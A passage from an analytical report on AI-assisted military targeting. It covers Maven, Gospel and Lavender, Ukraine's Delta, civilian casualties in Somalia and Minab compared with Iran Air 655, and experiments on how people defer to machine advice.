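People can also use less time than they have. One officer, who was in the loop throughout, described to Manson how he agreed with Maven's detections in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard (2026) express the same concern in *Speed, Scale and Disregard*, a study for the Norwegian Refugee Council, but they set AI among other causes of civilian harm, such as heavy explosives in towns and an overly broad idea of what counts as a military target. More time for review would do little about these other causes, because a careful reviewer still applies the rules she has.

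### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's air force ran short of targets in Gaza in 2014. The military's intelligence directorate set up a targeting division in 2019 to prevent this from happening again, but the air force ran short again in 2021. The division uses a system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", which searches surveillance data for buildings, equipment and people that may belong to an armed group, and recommends targets to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. Aviv Kohavi, who headed the Israeli military until 2023, said that the system produced 100 targets a day during the war of May 2021, whereas analysts had previously found about 50 a year. Yet only about 200 of the 1,500 targets that Israel struck in that war came from the Gospel. An American think tank that studied the war also found that analysts had thrown away the records of things they had examined and judged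 not to be targets, so the system's developers had plenty of examples of targets and few of anything else.

In 2024 six Israeli intelligence officers anonymously described a second system, Lavender, to the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call. They said it rated men in Gaza by their resemblance to known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that its list at one point held 37,000 names. The military approved its wide use after checking a sample and finding it right about 90 per cent of the time. One officer said he gave each target "20 seconds" and approved dozens a day, and that his only value was as a "stamp of approval". Another defended the practice, saying that a junior militant did not merit more of an army's time in war, so the army had to accept the software's margin of error.

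If the sample was representative, a 10 per cent error rate means that about 3,700 of the 37,000 men were wrongly listed. At 20 seconds a name, one person could approve the entire list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Nobody has published the size of the sample or how the checkers knew the right answers. The 90 per cent figure also measures only whether a man belonged to an armed group, so an identification could count as correct even if the strike killed his children. Officers said the military preferred to attack junior militants at home, where they were easier to find, and often used unguided bombs that destroyed the whole house.

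The Israeli military rejects much of this account. It says it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It describes the "system" as a database for cross-referencing intelligence that does not list people whom soldiers may attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

The two accounts of review time may both be accurate, since the military describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did. The two sides disagree more directly about what Lavender is. Six anonymous witnesses cannot establish how a whole army behaved, but their accounts are detailed, and several implicate themselves. Software logs showing when an analyst opened and approved each file could settle whether reviews took 20 seconds, but Israel has not released any.

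Much of what troubled the officers was a matter of policy. An official who had worked on targeting in earlier Gaza operations told *The Guardian* that the homes of junior members had not been targets before. He believed that rank stopped mattering after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Lavender supplied names on a scale that was useful only because the rule had changed, and the new rule would have been hard to carry out without a similar system.

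### Delta and other tools in Ukraine

Soldiers and volunteer programmers began building Delta, Ukraine's best-known system, in the years after Russia's first invasion in 2014, because units could not easily see what their neighbours had seen. It puts reports from drones, satellites, sensors and troops on one digital map, and its developers later added image recognition to mark vehicles in drone video. The advice an officer gets from Delta is mainly a picture of the battlefield, not a list of people to kill. Other Ukrainian software, such as GIS Arta, helps assign a target to the artillery best placed to hit it.

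American officers using Maven supplied some of Ukraine's information. From spring 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps sent Ukraine "points of interest", a name chosen to avoid suggesting that the United States was at war. Each typically gave a time, an elevation and a slightly imprecise location. Kraus reports that the corps sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest. Ukrainian officers then considered each point and decided what to attack.

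The targets were also easier to recognise, because a camera can show a tank in a field but not whether a man belongs to an armed group. Even so, snow, dense foliage and decoys reduced Maven's accuracy in Ukraine. None of this proves that Delta makes fewer mistakes than Lavender. The two armies fought different enemies over different ground, and Ukraine had its own citizens living near many of the targets. But the contrast supports Wood and colleagues' objection to debating "AI" in general, since similar techniques can help a gunner find a howitzer or an intelligence officer approve the bombing of a family home.

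### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm from American strikes in Somalia, where the system arrived in December 2017 (Shabibi, 2026). In *Maven's dawn*, published in November with the news site The Intercept, the group used its archive of those strikes to try to test advocates' claim that AI targeting makes strikes more precise.

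Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the study's counts for the two years before Maven's arrival and the two years after. Alleged American strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

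Most of the extra deaths were associated with the increase in strikes. The earlier period had 0.39 deaths per strike. At that rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the remaining 19 deaths are explained by strikes being deadlier on average. The 60 deaths may still be related to Maven, because one of its purposes is to help forces find and hit more targets.

The main rival explanation is a change in the rules. In early 2017 President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The declaration loosened those rules and, The Intercept (2019) reported, reduced vetting of strikes by other agencies. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes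 could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths from each.

The timing supports this explanation. Amnesty International counted 34 strikes in the roughly nine months between Trump's declaration and the end of 2017, or just under four a month. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* reports that US Africa Command carried out 47 in 2018, also just under four a month. The pace had jumped before Maven arrived and barely changed in Maven's first year. It jumped again in early 2019, with 28 strikes by March. These counts differ from Airwars' and can't simply replace them, but they show that the "before" period mixes months under the old rules with months under the new ones. The "after" period is also mixed. The troops in Somalia disconnected Maven's software when they first received it, so its arrival doesn't reliably show when they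 began to rely on it.

The casualty figures also have weaknesses. Africa Command argued at the time that the militant group al-Shabaab used old or doctored footage and coerced people into making false claims. According to a critique in Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, some of the strikes Airwars attributes to the United States rest on a single source that mentions only "international partners". Airwars also took over the count from another organisation in spring 2019, during the later period. Its nine-month review raised the totals for years going back to 2007, but recent deaths are usually easier to document than old ones.

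The study therefore cannot show that Maven caused the increase, and Shabibi and The Intercept do not claim otherwise. It does give some reason to doubt the opposite claim, that Maven made strikes in Somalia much safer for civilians. If it did, the looser rules must have done enough harm to hide the improvement, and nobody has produced figures showing that they did. In response to the study, a Palantir spokesperson called the technology critical to protecting civilians but offered no comparison.

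### Strikes that nobody can compare

A convincing test would compare civilian deaths in strikes where staff used Maven and strikes where they did not, under the same rules and in similar places. Outside researchers cannot do this because Maven's budget is classified and the programme has for years been exempt from American freedom-of-information requests. Even single cases can take years to emerge. In 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. By the survivor's account, it was carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press. Two of them died, and the third, named Barakat, lost an arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, through Manson's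 book.

The detection seems to have been correct, since there was a vehicle on the road. Someone then had to judge, during the raid, who was inside it. This would count as a success in a test that scored Maven on finding vehicles.

The military may not be able to make the comparison either. On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer later said that Maven's image recognition had helped find them. One strike hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence. When Airwars and *The Independent* asked whether AI had contributed to the error, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it, then said the military had "no way of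 knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the technology officer had described.

That is a record-keeping problem, and it looks fairly easy to fix. Whitworth's agency already puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products, and an officer could copy that notice into the file of any strike that relied on such a product. Airwars has read hundreds of the American military's assessments of civilian harm and has found none that examined the technology used to select the target.

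## What investigators found about two mistaken attacks

Counts of strikes and deaths cannot explain why a particular attack went wrong, but an inquiry can if its investigators see the records and publish their findings. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab after Maven had reportedly recommended the site as a target. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, although the ship's computers were recording a steady climb along a commercial route. The Pentagon published a detailed report on the airliner within seven weeks, but nearly nine months after the strike on the school, it had not published its findings on that attack.

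### The school in Minab

The war began on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school learned that Tehran was under attack, decided at about 11 a.m. to close, and began calling parents. The first missiles arrived at about 11:22, while many parents were still on their way. Forensic Architecture, a London research group that reconstructed the attack with Sky News, counted nine strikes on the area within a minute and a half. The school was the fourth building hit. The missiles were Tomahawks, which only the United States is using in this war.

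Counts of the dead differ. Minab's prosecutor, Ebrahim Taheri, counted 156: 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children, as Shalev reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* gave a figure of at least 175 in March, when many remains had yet to be identified. A separate UN letter in July cited information that at least 168 people had died but did not present this as a final count, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*.

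The prosecutor's and the mission's death counts differ by only one, but they may not be independent. The mission could not enter Iran, and its report also covers the Iranian government's killing of protesters. In UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026), the mission's chair explained that the evidence for the whole report was 73 interviews, images, expert advice and 75 documents from that same government.

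### How a school stayed on a target list

The school building once stood inside a base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that a fence went up between the school and the base sometime from 2013 to 2016, Defense One (2026) reported. Satellite images show a separate wall by October 2016, a football pitch by August 2017, and pink and blue paint on the walls by 2018. The school also had a website. But American records still described the building as military. Bloomberg's sources said it was labeled a Revolutionary Guards facility, while two people told *The Washington Post* that it was labeled a factory or an arms depot.

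The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded that the building was a school, but in a system with no connection to the one that target planners used. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees both its old target database and the intended replacement, and the move from one to the other was running late. The analyst had already made the important judgement, but nobody completed the clerical task of copying the correction into the right file.

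CNN reported in July that intelligence systems had also warned users that the information about the site was out of date, and that users ignored the warnings. Yet staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale data. Both accounts could be true if the warning appeared in the database but not in Maven, or if so many files carried warnings that people had stopped reading them. Engineers could fix the first problem by connecting the two programs, but for the second the military would need more people to update the files.

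Comparing old and new satellite images would have revealed the new walls and the separate entrance. Military experts said in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that it is unclear whether anyone asked for such a comparison. Without it, a reviewer who trusted the old label had little reason to doubt that the whole area was a base.

The military also had little time to compile targets because President Trump pressed in the last days of February for an overwhelming opening assault, officials told Bloomberg. The school site was among the targets Maven recommended for the first day, and the military's civilian-harm specialists did not assess it. Bloomberg's sources linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. An inspector general's report found that the military no longer had the people or tools to comply with two laws on civilian casualties.

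Somebody then approved the target. Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets, and Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. That person was probably in a similar position to the officer who approved the strike on the invented depot at Ostrel. Her screen showed a military building, and the correction was somewhere she would not have looked.

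At 1:47 p.m., Iranian news outlets began reporting an attack on a girls' school, and a second round of strikes on the area followed at about 2:30. Forensic Architecture argues that American forces could still have reassessed the target in between.

| Failure | Who could have stopped it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The record kept its old military label | DIA staff who maintained the record | Leaked preliminary finding; satellite images |
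| The 2019 note never reached the target file | The analyst's supervisors; managers of the databases | Press accounts |
| Nobody is known to have compared images | Targeting staff, by requesting a comparison | Unnamed sources and outside experts |
| Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site | Leaders who cut the team; commanders who could have waited for it | Unnamed sources |
| Staff accepted Maven's recommendation | Analysts and the approving officer | Unnamed sources |
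| Strikes resumed after the first news reports | Commanders on duty that afternoon | Forensic Architecture's reconstruction |

Nobody in any of these positions has answered publicly for the strike.

### Official statements and anonymous accounts

The American government has said little on the record. Trump blamed Iran on 7 March. Four days later *The New York Times* reported a preliminary military finding that American forces were responsible and had probably used outdated coordinates from the DIA. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In June Trump said that "nobody" had attacked the school intentionally. The title of Frankel's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) suggests that the Associated Press was still looking for a full official account in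 July. Most of what the public knows about decisions inside the military comes from unnamed officials.

The unnamed officials' emphasis changed over the year. In March, Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI. Defense One already pointed to Maven's speed, and a Ukrainian drone developer called the strike an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, according to Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). On 18 September, Bloomberg published an account from people involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. Officials described a "cascade of preventable failures" that included gaps in information about the site, cuts to civilian-protection staff and overreliance on AI. The sources said some people at Central Command had put too much confidence in Maven's recommendations.

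These accounts conflict less than the headlines did. Relying too heavily on software is a human error, so an official could truthfully blame people in March and overreliance in September. The later account is more useful because it explains why people failed to check. It also suits some officers, since one who trusted an approved system looks less careless than one who ignored a warning. The earlier account better suits the officials who bought the system.

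Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That could be correct even if Bloomberg's sources are right, because a program that passes on a wrong label unchanged has not malfunctioned. Its designers may still have given users too little reason to question the label. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

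The UN mission is the only official body to have published a full finding. On 17 September it concluded that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed a war crime. A criminal court would apply a higher standard. The mission called the crime "launching an indiscriminate attack", according to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026). It found no evidence of military use of the school and rejected the possibility that a missile had strayed from the base next door. According to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), it found that American forces had not sufficiently verified the intelligence they relied on, which placed a senior Iranian commander at the site. It judged that they knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly.

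Most of the American leaks concern the old label and do not mention the commander. Both explanations may be true, if a report about the commander made the base an urgent target and the label made the school look like part of it. Nobody has confirmed this, and the US government did not reply to the mission's three letters. Rona, in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026), thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. Recklessness depends on what particular people knew, and the mission had the least access to evidence about that.

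The Pentagon's own report could supply that evidence. Investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike, but the military delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Twenty-five senators asked for the findings in July, around the time Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) was published. In October Representative Jason Crow asked for a release date, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. The Pentagon had still released nothing by 26 November, after the elections, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

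### Bad data, bad process or too much trust

If bad data explains the strike, it could have happened without Maven, because a planner with a paper list would have found the same label. American forces made a similar mistake in 1999, when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after consulting maps and databases that did not show its current address. Crootof (2026) also groups Minab with a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan and a 2021 strike there on misidentified civilians. The wrong label is the best-supported part of the Minab account, but it does not explain why the error lasted about ten years, including several after an analyst spotted it.

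A bad process could explain that. Suppose three people review each target, and each catches nine wrong targets in ten. If they use different evidence, the chance that a wrong target gets past all of them is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one in a thousand. If all three read the same outdated record, the extra reviewers add very little, and as many as one wrong target in ten gets through. Civilian-harm specialists would have been valuable at Minab mainly because their job was to look for different things, such as children arriving in the morning. The same applies to a comparison of satellite images. The staff cuts and the rushed schedule are therefore more than background, since they removed the checks that did not depend on the label.

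Showing that staff trusted Maven too much is harder. It requires evidence that they skipped a check because the system had recommended the site. An officer with a few minutes for each target might have skipped the check even without Maven's recommendation. Investigators could test this by examining targets that planners had chosen for the same day without Maven's recommendation. If staff compared images only for those targets, they trusted Maven too much. If they didn't compare images for either group, they were probably just short of time.

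Bloomberg's sources may have seen evidence of this kind, but they have not made it public. For now, the best explanation is that a record was wrong and the process had lost most of the independent checks that might have caught the error. Overreliance on Maven is a plausible additional cause, and the reported belief that the system would flag old data makes it more plausible. If overreliance did contribute, better data alone could not fix it.

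### Iran Air Flight 655

The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that combined radar tracks and showed them to the crew. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. About seven minutes later, the *Vincennes* fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

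Recent writers draw opposite lessons from the case. Some say the crew showed automation bias by trusting a computer that had identified the airliner as a fighter. Others say the computer had the right data and the crew rejected it. The official US investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered and reported.

| | What the system recorded | What key crew members believed |
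|---|---|---|
| Altitude at launch | About 12,000 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |
| Identification signal | A code that civilian aircraft use | A military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |

The crew identified the aircraft as an F-14. Aegis did not, because its radar could not tell one type of aircraft from another. A sailor saw a military code, probably because his equipment was still pointed at Bandar Abbas and had picked up a signal from a military aircraft there. His reliance on that code resembles automation bias, but better handling of the equipment would have prevented the mistake.

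The crew did not knowingly reject the correct altitude. The large screens in front of the captain, Will Rogers, did not show altitude. Sailors had to call up the altitude on a small display and compare successive readings to see whether the aircraft was rising or falling. Rogers heard over the ship's internal voice circuit that the aircraft was descending towards him. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. He thought that stress and an expectation of attack had led crew members to distort the data unconsciously, and called this "scenario fulfillment".

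Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School later proposed another cause. Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a distant American aircraft that was descending. A sailor who entered the old number could have read out the altitude of the wrong plane. If so, the system's design deserves more blame than Fogarty gave it.

The crew had other warnings. A sailor checked a timetable of civilian flights but missed Flight 655. Another called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this. The captain of the nearby frigate USS *Sides* had judged that the aircraft was not a threat. Neither popular label covers all of this, because the system recorded the correct data, the display made it hard to see, and frightened people reported something else.

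At Minab the American military also had the information that would have prevented the attack. But Rogers had only minutes and believed his ship was in danger, whereas target planners had had years to correct the file on a stationary building that could not attack anyone. Stress is therefore less of an excuse at Minab, although the people compiling the first day's list may have felt similar pressure. The remedies also differ, since the *Vincennes* needed a display that showed whether an aircraft was climbing, and the planners needed someone to move a note from one database to another.

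The Minab attack shows that a person's approval is not enough to keep a school off a target list. But a single case cannot show how often Maven's users make such mistakes, or whether the same staff would have made fewer without it. To find out, somebody would have to check the roughly 1,000 other targets of the first day, including those that nobody complained about. The UN mission examined one of them, a sports centre in the town of Lamerd, where 22 civilians were killed or wounded. According to Rona, the mission objected to the choice of a weapon that scatters fragments over a wide area. More recent data about a school would not have changed that choice.

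### What happened afterwards

Senior officers got the facts wrong at first in 1988, too. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters on the day of the attack that the airliner had been descending outside its commercial corridor. Fogarty's report, published that August, corrected his account but omitted that the *Vincennes* had been in Iranian waters, which Crowe acknowledged in 1992. The Pentagon disciplined nobody, and the Navy later gave Rogers a medal for his time in command. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability.

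The United States has not formally accepted responsibility for the strike on Minab. The UN mission called for full compensation, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). The Pentagon's inquiry could lead to disciplinary action. In November, Representative Thomas Massie cited the strike in an article of impeachment against Defence Secretary Hegseth, whom he accused of weakening the protection of civilians.

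Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and is using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Some targeting experts want software to compare military records with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This check might well have flagged the school in Minab. It would also give hurried staff another system they expect to flag stale data, so someone should test how many known errors it misses before they rely on it.

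## Experiments and surveys on how people use machine advice

The Minab strike can't be repeated without Maven, so investigators can only guess how the same staff would have acted without its recommendation. In an experiment, researchers know the right answer, decide when the machine will be wrong and record what people do next. However, the tasks are simple and no lives are at stake. Surveys cost less and reach more people, but they record what people think of machine advice, which can differ from how they use it.

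### The nine-country experiment

Earlier experiments on automation bias tended to be small, American and about civilian work. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a 2022 experiment on 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had to identify ten more aircraft within seven or ten seconds each, with some of the features hidden. They gave an answer, received a recommendation from a "team member", and could then keep their answer or change it.

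The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right or wrong and whether it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They also varied whether that source had had "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. In about one round in nine, participants received no recommendation. Participants had already chosen an answer, so any change shows the influence of the advice.

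Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice, and did so more often when the adviser was well tested. When the adviser was still being tested, they preferred an AI adviser to a human one. Participants who had failed every practice round changed their answers in response to AI advice over a quarter of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

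The study's best-known finding is that people with middling knowledge of AI were the most likely to change their answers to follow its advice. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's familiarity with AI, experience of using it and factual knowledge about it. They estimated that people with the lowest scores changed their answers to follow AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with middling scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. They see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

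But the advice was wrong about half the time, regardless of how well tested its source was said to be, so a switching rate of 16 per cent could reflect either good judgement or stubbornness. A smaller result, for people who had done badly during practice, is more informative. Among those with the least AI background, about half of the switches corrected an error and the other half replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Among those with the most background, nearly 70 per cent of switches corrected an error.

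Horowitz and Kahn defended studying the general public by arguing that there was no reason to expect military staff to perform this task differently.

### West Point cadets

Three years later, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin checked that assumption with future officers in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets on a compulsory course at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 236 completed the same aircraft test. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the nine-country study who had been to university and were no older than 25.

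The count of mistakes includes only trials with AI advice from the five easier rounds, in which enough of the aircraft was visible to work out the answer. A trial is one person's response to one aircraft.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed wrong advice, adjusted, as a share of wrong-advice trials | 8.3% | 18.2% |

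The first two percentages for wrong advice understate the danger because they are shares of all trials, including those in which the advice was correct. The researchers chose right or wrong advice at random, so about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials should have involved wrong advice. Twenty errors in 258 trials is 7.8 per cent. The same calculation for civilians gives 143 errors in 796 trials, or 18 per cent.

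The adjusted figures in the last row come from a statistical model of 870 wrong-advice trials. The model adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and knowledge of it. These adjustments change the figures little, so nearly all of the apparent doubling comes from the change of denominator. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians, do not overlap.

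Suppose a headquarters receives 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. The number of errors that get past the reviewers is

*wrong recommendations* × *rate of following wrong advice*,

which is 50 × 0.083, or about 4, for reviewers like the cadets and 50 × 0.182, or about 9, for reviewers like the civilians. Careful reviewers would therefore more than halve the errors, but four wrong targets would still go forward.

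The figures for rejecting correct advice are much less reliable. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, and that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not reduce their algorithm aversion. They report counting trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer. But 236 cadets answering five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, would produce about 524 trials with advice, almost exactly the number counted. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed. If so, a cadet who correctly answered "enemy", got the same answer from the AI and kept hers was counted as rejecting correct advice. The true rate of aversion could be far lower than 44 per cent, and the similarity between the groups may be meaningless.

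Including those trials would have the opposite effect on the wrong-advice figures. Some people would already have been wrong when the AI agreed with them, so they would have had no right answer to abandon. The chance that wrong advice overturns a right answer would be higher than 8 or 18 per cent.

### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues cautiously suggest that West Point's training in decision-making and AI made the difference. Cadets did know more about AI than the civilians. They also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, whereas the civilians hardly distinguished between them. Paying attention to an adviser's record is a good habit when the record is true, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy, so a supplier's exaggerated claims would presumably have swayed the cadets too.

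A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have little to lose by accepting a teammate's answer. The gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. In the same statistical model, neither knowledge of AI nor attitudes to it predicted who would follow wrong advice, which counts against the view that learning about AI protected the cadets. The groups also differed in nationality and in the year they took the test. To find out whether the training works, West Point would have to give it to a randomly chosen half of a class and test everyone afterwards.

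### From a quiz to a headquarters

The aircraft test took a median of 12 minutes and earned cadets a tiny bonus on their course marks. In combat the same people would be tired and a superior might be waiting for the answer, but they might also be more careful with lives at stake. The test alone therefore does not show whether their error rate in combat would be higher or lower.

Other differences suggest it would be higher. Cadets had to identify each aircraft before they saw any advice, while a Maven user sees a yellow box already drawn around a possible target. The cadets' adviser was also wrong half the time. An army would reject software that inaccurate, and people check more accurate software less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy.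 Better software could therefore make fewer wrong recommendations, but its users could accept a larger share of them.

The cadets could also check the advice against the shape of a wing. A reviewer whose only record of the school in Minab listed it as a military building had no comparable check. Because the experiment always supplied a recommendation, it could not measure how often people miss what a machine does not flag. Kahn and colleagues add that an army may order its staff to trust a system more than it deserves. Whoever wrote the procedure would be at fault for the resulting errors, and tests of individual cadets would not predict them.

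### Enemies, civilians and a robot that guessed

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much greater deference. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that a mistaken strike could kill children.

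The 135 participants in the first experiment reversed 58.3 per cent of their identifications when the robot disagreed, and the 423 online participants in the second reversed 67.3 per cent. In those rounds, accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent in the second, which is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. Giving it a human face and gestures made little difference, since a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box still led to reversals 65.1 per cent of the time.

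An adviser who disagrees with a person half the time is either much better at the task than that person or not worth consulting. Participants received no feedback to help them judge which was true of the robot, and most seem to have assumed that it was better. Online participants rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Participants were somewhat more reluctant to give up a judgement that the people in the image were civilians, which suggests that they took the task seriously.

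These rates are not directly comparable with West Point's, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only the rounds in which the robot disagreed. The rates probably also differ partly because the cadets had visible features to reason about, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a symbol that had vanished. Real analysts can usually reopen an image, if the software includes it and they have time. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task bears no resemblance to military procedures, and they did not test soldiers. Their result is best read as a warning about reviewers who have only a machine's verdict and an uncertain first impression.

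The effect of time pressure is harder to isolate. In the nine-country study, people switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds allowed less time, hid more of the aircraft and always came last, so any of the three could be the cause.

### Language models and the work of analysts

Time pressure can also make machine advice more useful. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025), 29 German soldiers had half an hour to answer questions about a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria, using 50 news articles. Fourteen had a tool that used a language model to search and summarise the articles, and fifteen had an ordinary keyword search. The researchers counted as correct the answers of seven experienced analysts, who worked without AI or a time limit and took nearly four hours on average. One of the researchers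 works for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company.

The soldiers with the tool scored higher, and their estimates of the likelihood of various claims were closer to the experts'. The improvement was mostly on questions with short factual answers, such as how many people were injured. The researchers found no significant difference on questions that required an argument, but with so few participants they could easily have missed a modest one.

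The AI search got both trick questions wrong because it always found some passage that looked like an answer. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the gas attack, and the answer was none. This is a serious flaw in a targeting tool, since an analyst often needs to know when there is no evidence that a building is still in military use. Newer models may do better, and a ministry could check this cheaply before buying by including questions whose answer is "none" in its tests.

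Having more information does not guarantee a better judgement. Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, studied financial analysts before and after the data company FactSet launched an AI platform in 2023. Reports by analysts who adopted it drew on 40 per cent more sources and covered 34 per cent more topics, but their forecast errors rose by 59 per cent. Xue and colleagues think the reports contained a more balanced mix of good and bad news, which the analysts struggled to combine into one forecast, especially when they were already overloaded. The analysts were not randomly assigned to use the platform, and forecasting company earnings differs from judging an enemy's intentions. Still, a commander could easily mistake a longer intelligence report with more sources for a more accurate one. Intelligence analysts may also never learn whether they were right, whereas financial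 analysts can check their forecasts when companies publish their results.

The aircraft test and the German experiment were also far too short to show whether people lose skills when they rely on AI. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who both teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* that people do. They take from Aristotle the idea that people acquire practical wisdom by exercising it. They describe "moral deskilling", in which an officer who habitually defers to software gets less practice at noticing what matters morally in a situation, even if the software is usually right.

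Ringquist and Thompson describe a problem that calibrated reliance would not remove, because a staff that correctly accepts a thousand good recommendations has had little practice in handling the bad one that follows. But they offer no measurements, and officers might spend the time they save on harder judgements. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, a civilian paper from April 2026, reports related losses. An army could check its own staff for such losses by running one exercise a year without the software and comparing the results with those of earlier years.

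### What officers and the public say

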